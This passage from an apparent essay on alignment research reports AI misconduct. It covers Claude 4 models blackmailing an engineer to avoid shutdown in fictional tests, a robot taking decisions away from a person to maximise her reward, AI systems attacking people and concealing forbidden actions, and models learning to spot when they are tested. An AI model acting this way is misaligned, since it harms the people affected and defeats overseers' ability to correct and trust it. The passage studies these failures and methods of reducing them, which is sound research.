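Critics also objected that judging ordinary cases differs from finding an outcome that is safe to pursue without limit. Suppose a judge rates nearly every plan correctly but gives one bad plan in 10,000 a higher score than any good plan. Someone who asks about a dozen plans will probably never notice. A system that searches through a million bad plans will find about a hundred of these and choose one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe such a plan. If a person's mistakes leave her with only 60 per cent of the reward she could have, a machine that maximises her reward function can increase the total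 by taking over her decisions. They warn that a robot serving human preferences this way "would take control away from an irrational human", and note that their formalism does not account for self-determination.

This objection limits Barnett's conclusion without refuting it. GPT-4 is good evidence that text contains enough information to learn ordinary moral judgment, which earlier arguments about the complexity of value had left in doubt. But it is weak evidence about plans that no person has ever considered.

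In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might only predict morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises well, like many other things models learn. He adds that this alone would not make smarter-than-human AI easy to align. Experiments can test how far good behaviour generalises.

### From knowing to acting

A model can identify an action as wrong and still take it. In fictional tests, some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. One wrote that using the man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal.

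Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, while the tests let the model act by itself with software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what its original training text, including science fiction, had led it to expect of an AI. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

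| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| More of the same (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test. It also generalised better, since the model trained on it did best in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on cases like the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without this training.

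Inductive bias is a likely explanation. The rules "do not take the bait in this kind of story" and "act ethically" both fit a set of similar dilemmas, much as colour and digit both fitted the training labels in the simplicity-bias experiments. The narrower rule doesn't fit advice about other people's problems, so training on such advice favours the broader one.

In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues report that gains from such documents lasted through later training. They caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

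OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a much weaker result from similar material. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on as many about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In conversations, the first two scored about the same on most tests, and on one test the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. When the copies acted as agents, the average differences between them were not significant.

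The two companies' results are compatible. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic combined documents with examples of good answers and further safety training. OpenAI also used one narrow type of fictional scenario. Documents may help mainly when later training builds on them.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to expose the faults, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. But researchers can already measure all ten faults, whereas Kutasov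 and colleagues warned about situations nobody thought to test.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less favourable account of training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with the findings from May, which showed that some methods carry over much further than others, but it counts against Barnett's expectation that good behaviour generalises naturally, because much seems to depend on the kind of training.

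Researchers who test AI models also face the problem that Nora poses. A model that behaves well in a test may have learned a broad aversion to harm or a narrow rule about that type of test. OpenAI's researchers add that some training may only make models better at noticing when they are being tested. The behaviour in the test is the same in each case. The model's written reasoning can help distinguish these explanations, but Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. His team therefore examines the activity inside the network, as Armstrong and Mindermann suggested for Alice, and has to work out what that activity represents before using it as evidence of a motive.
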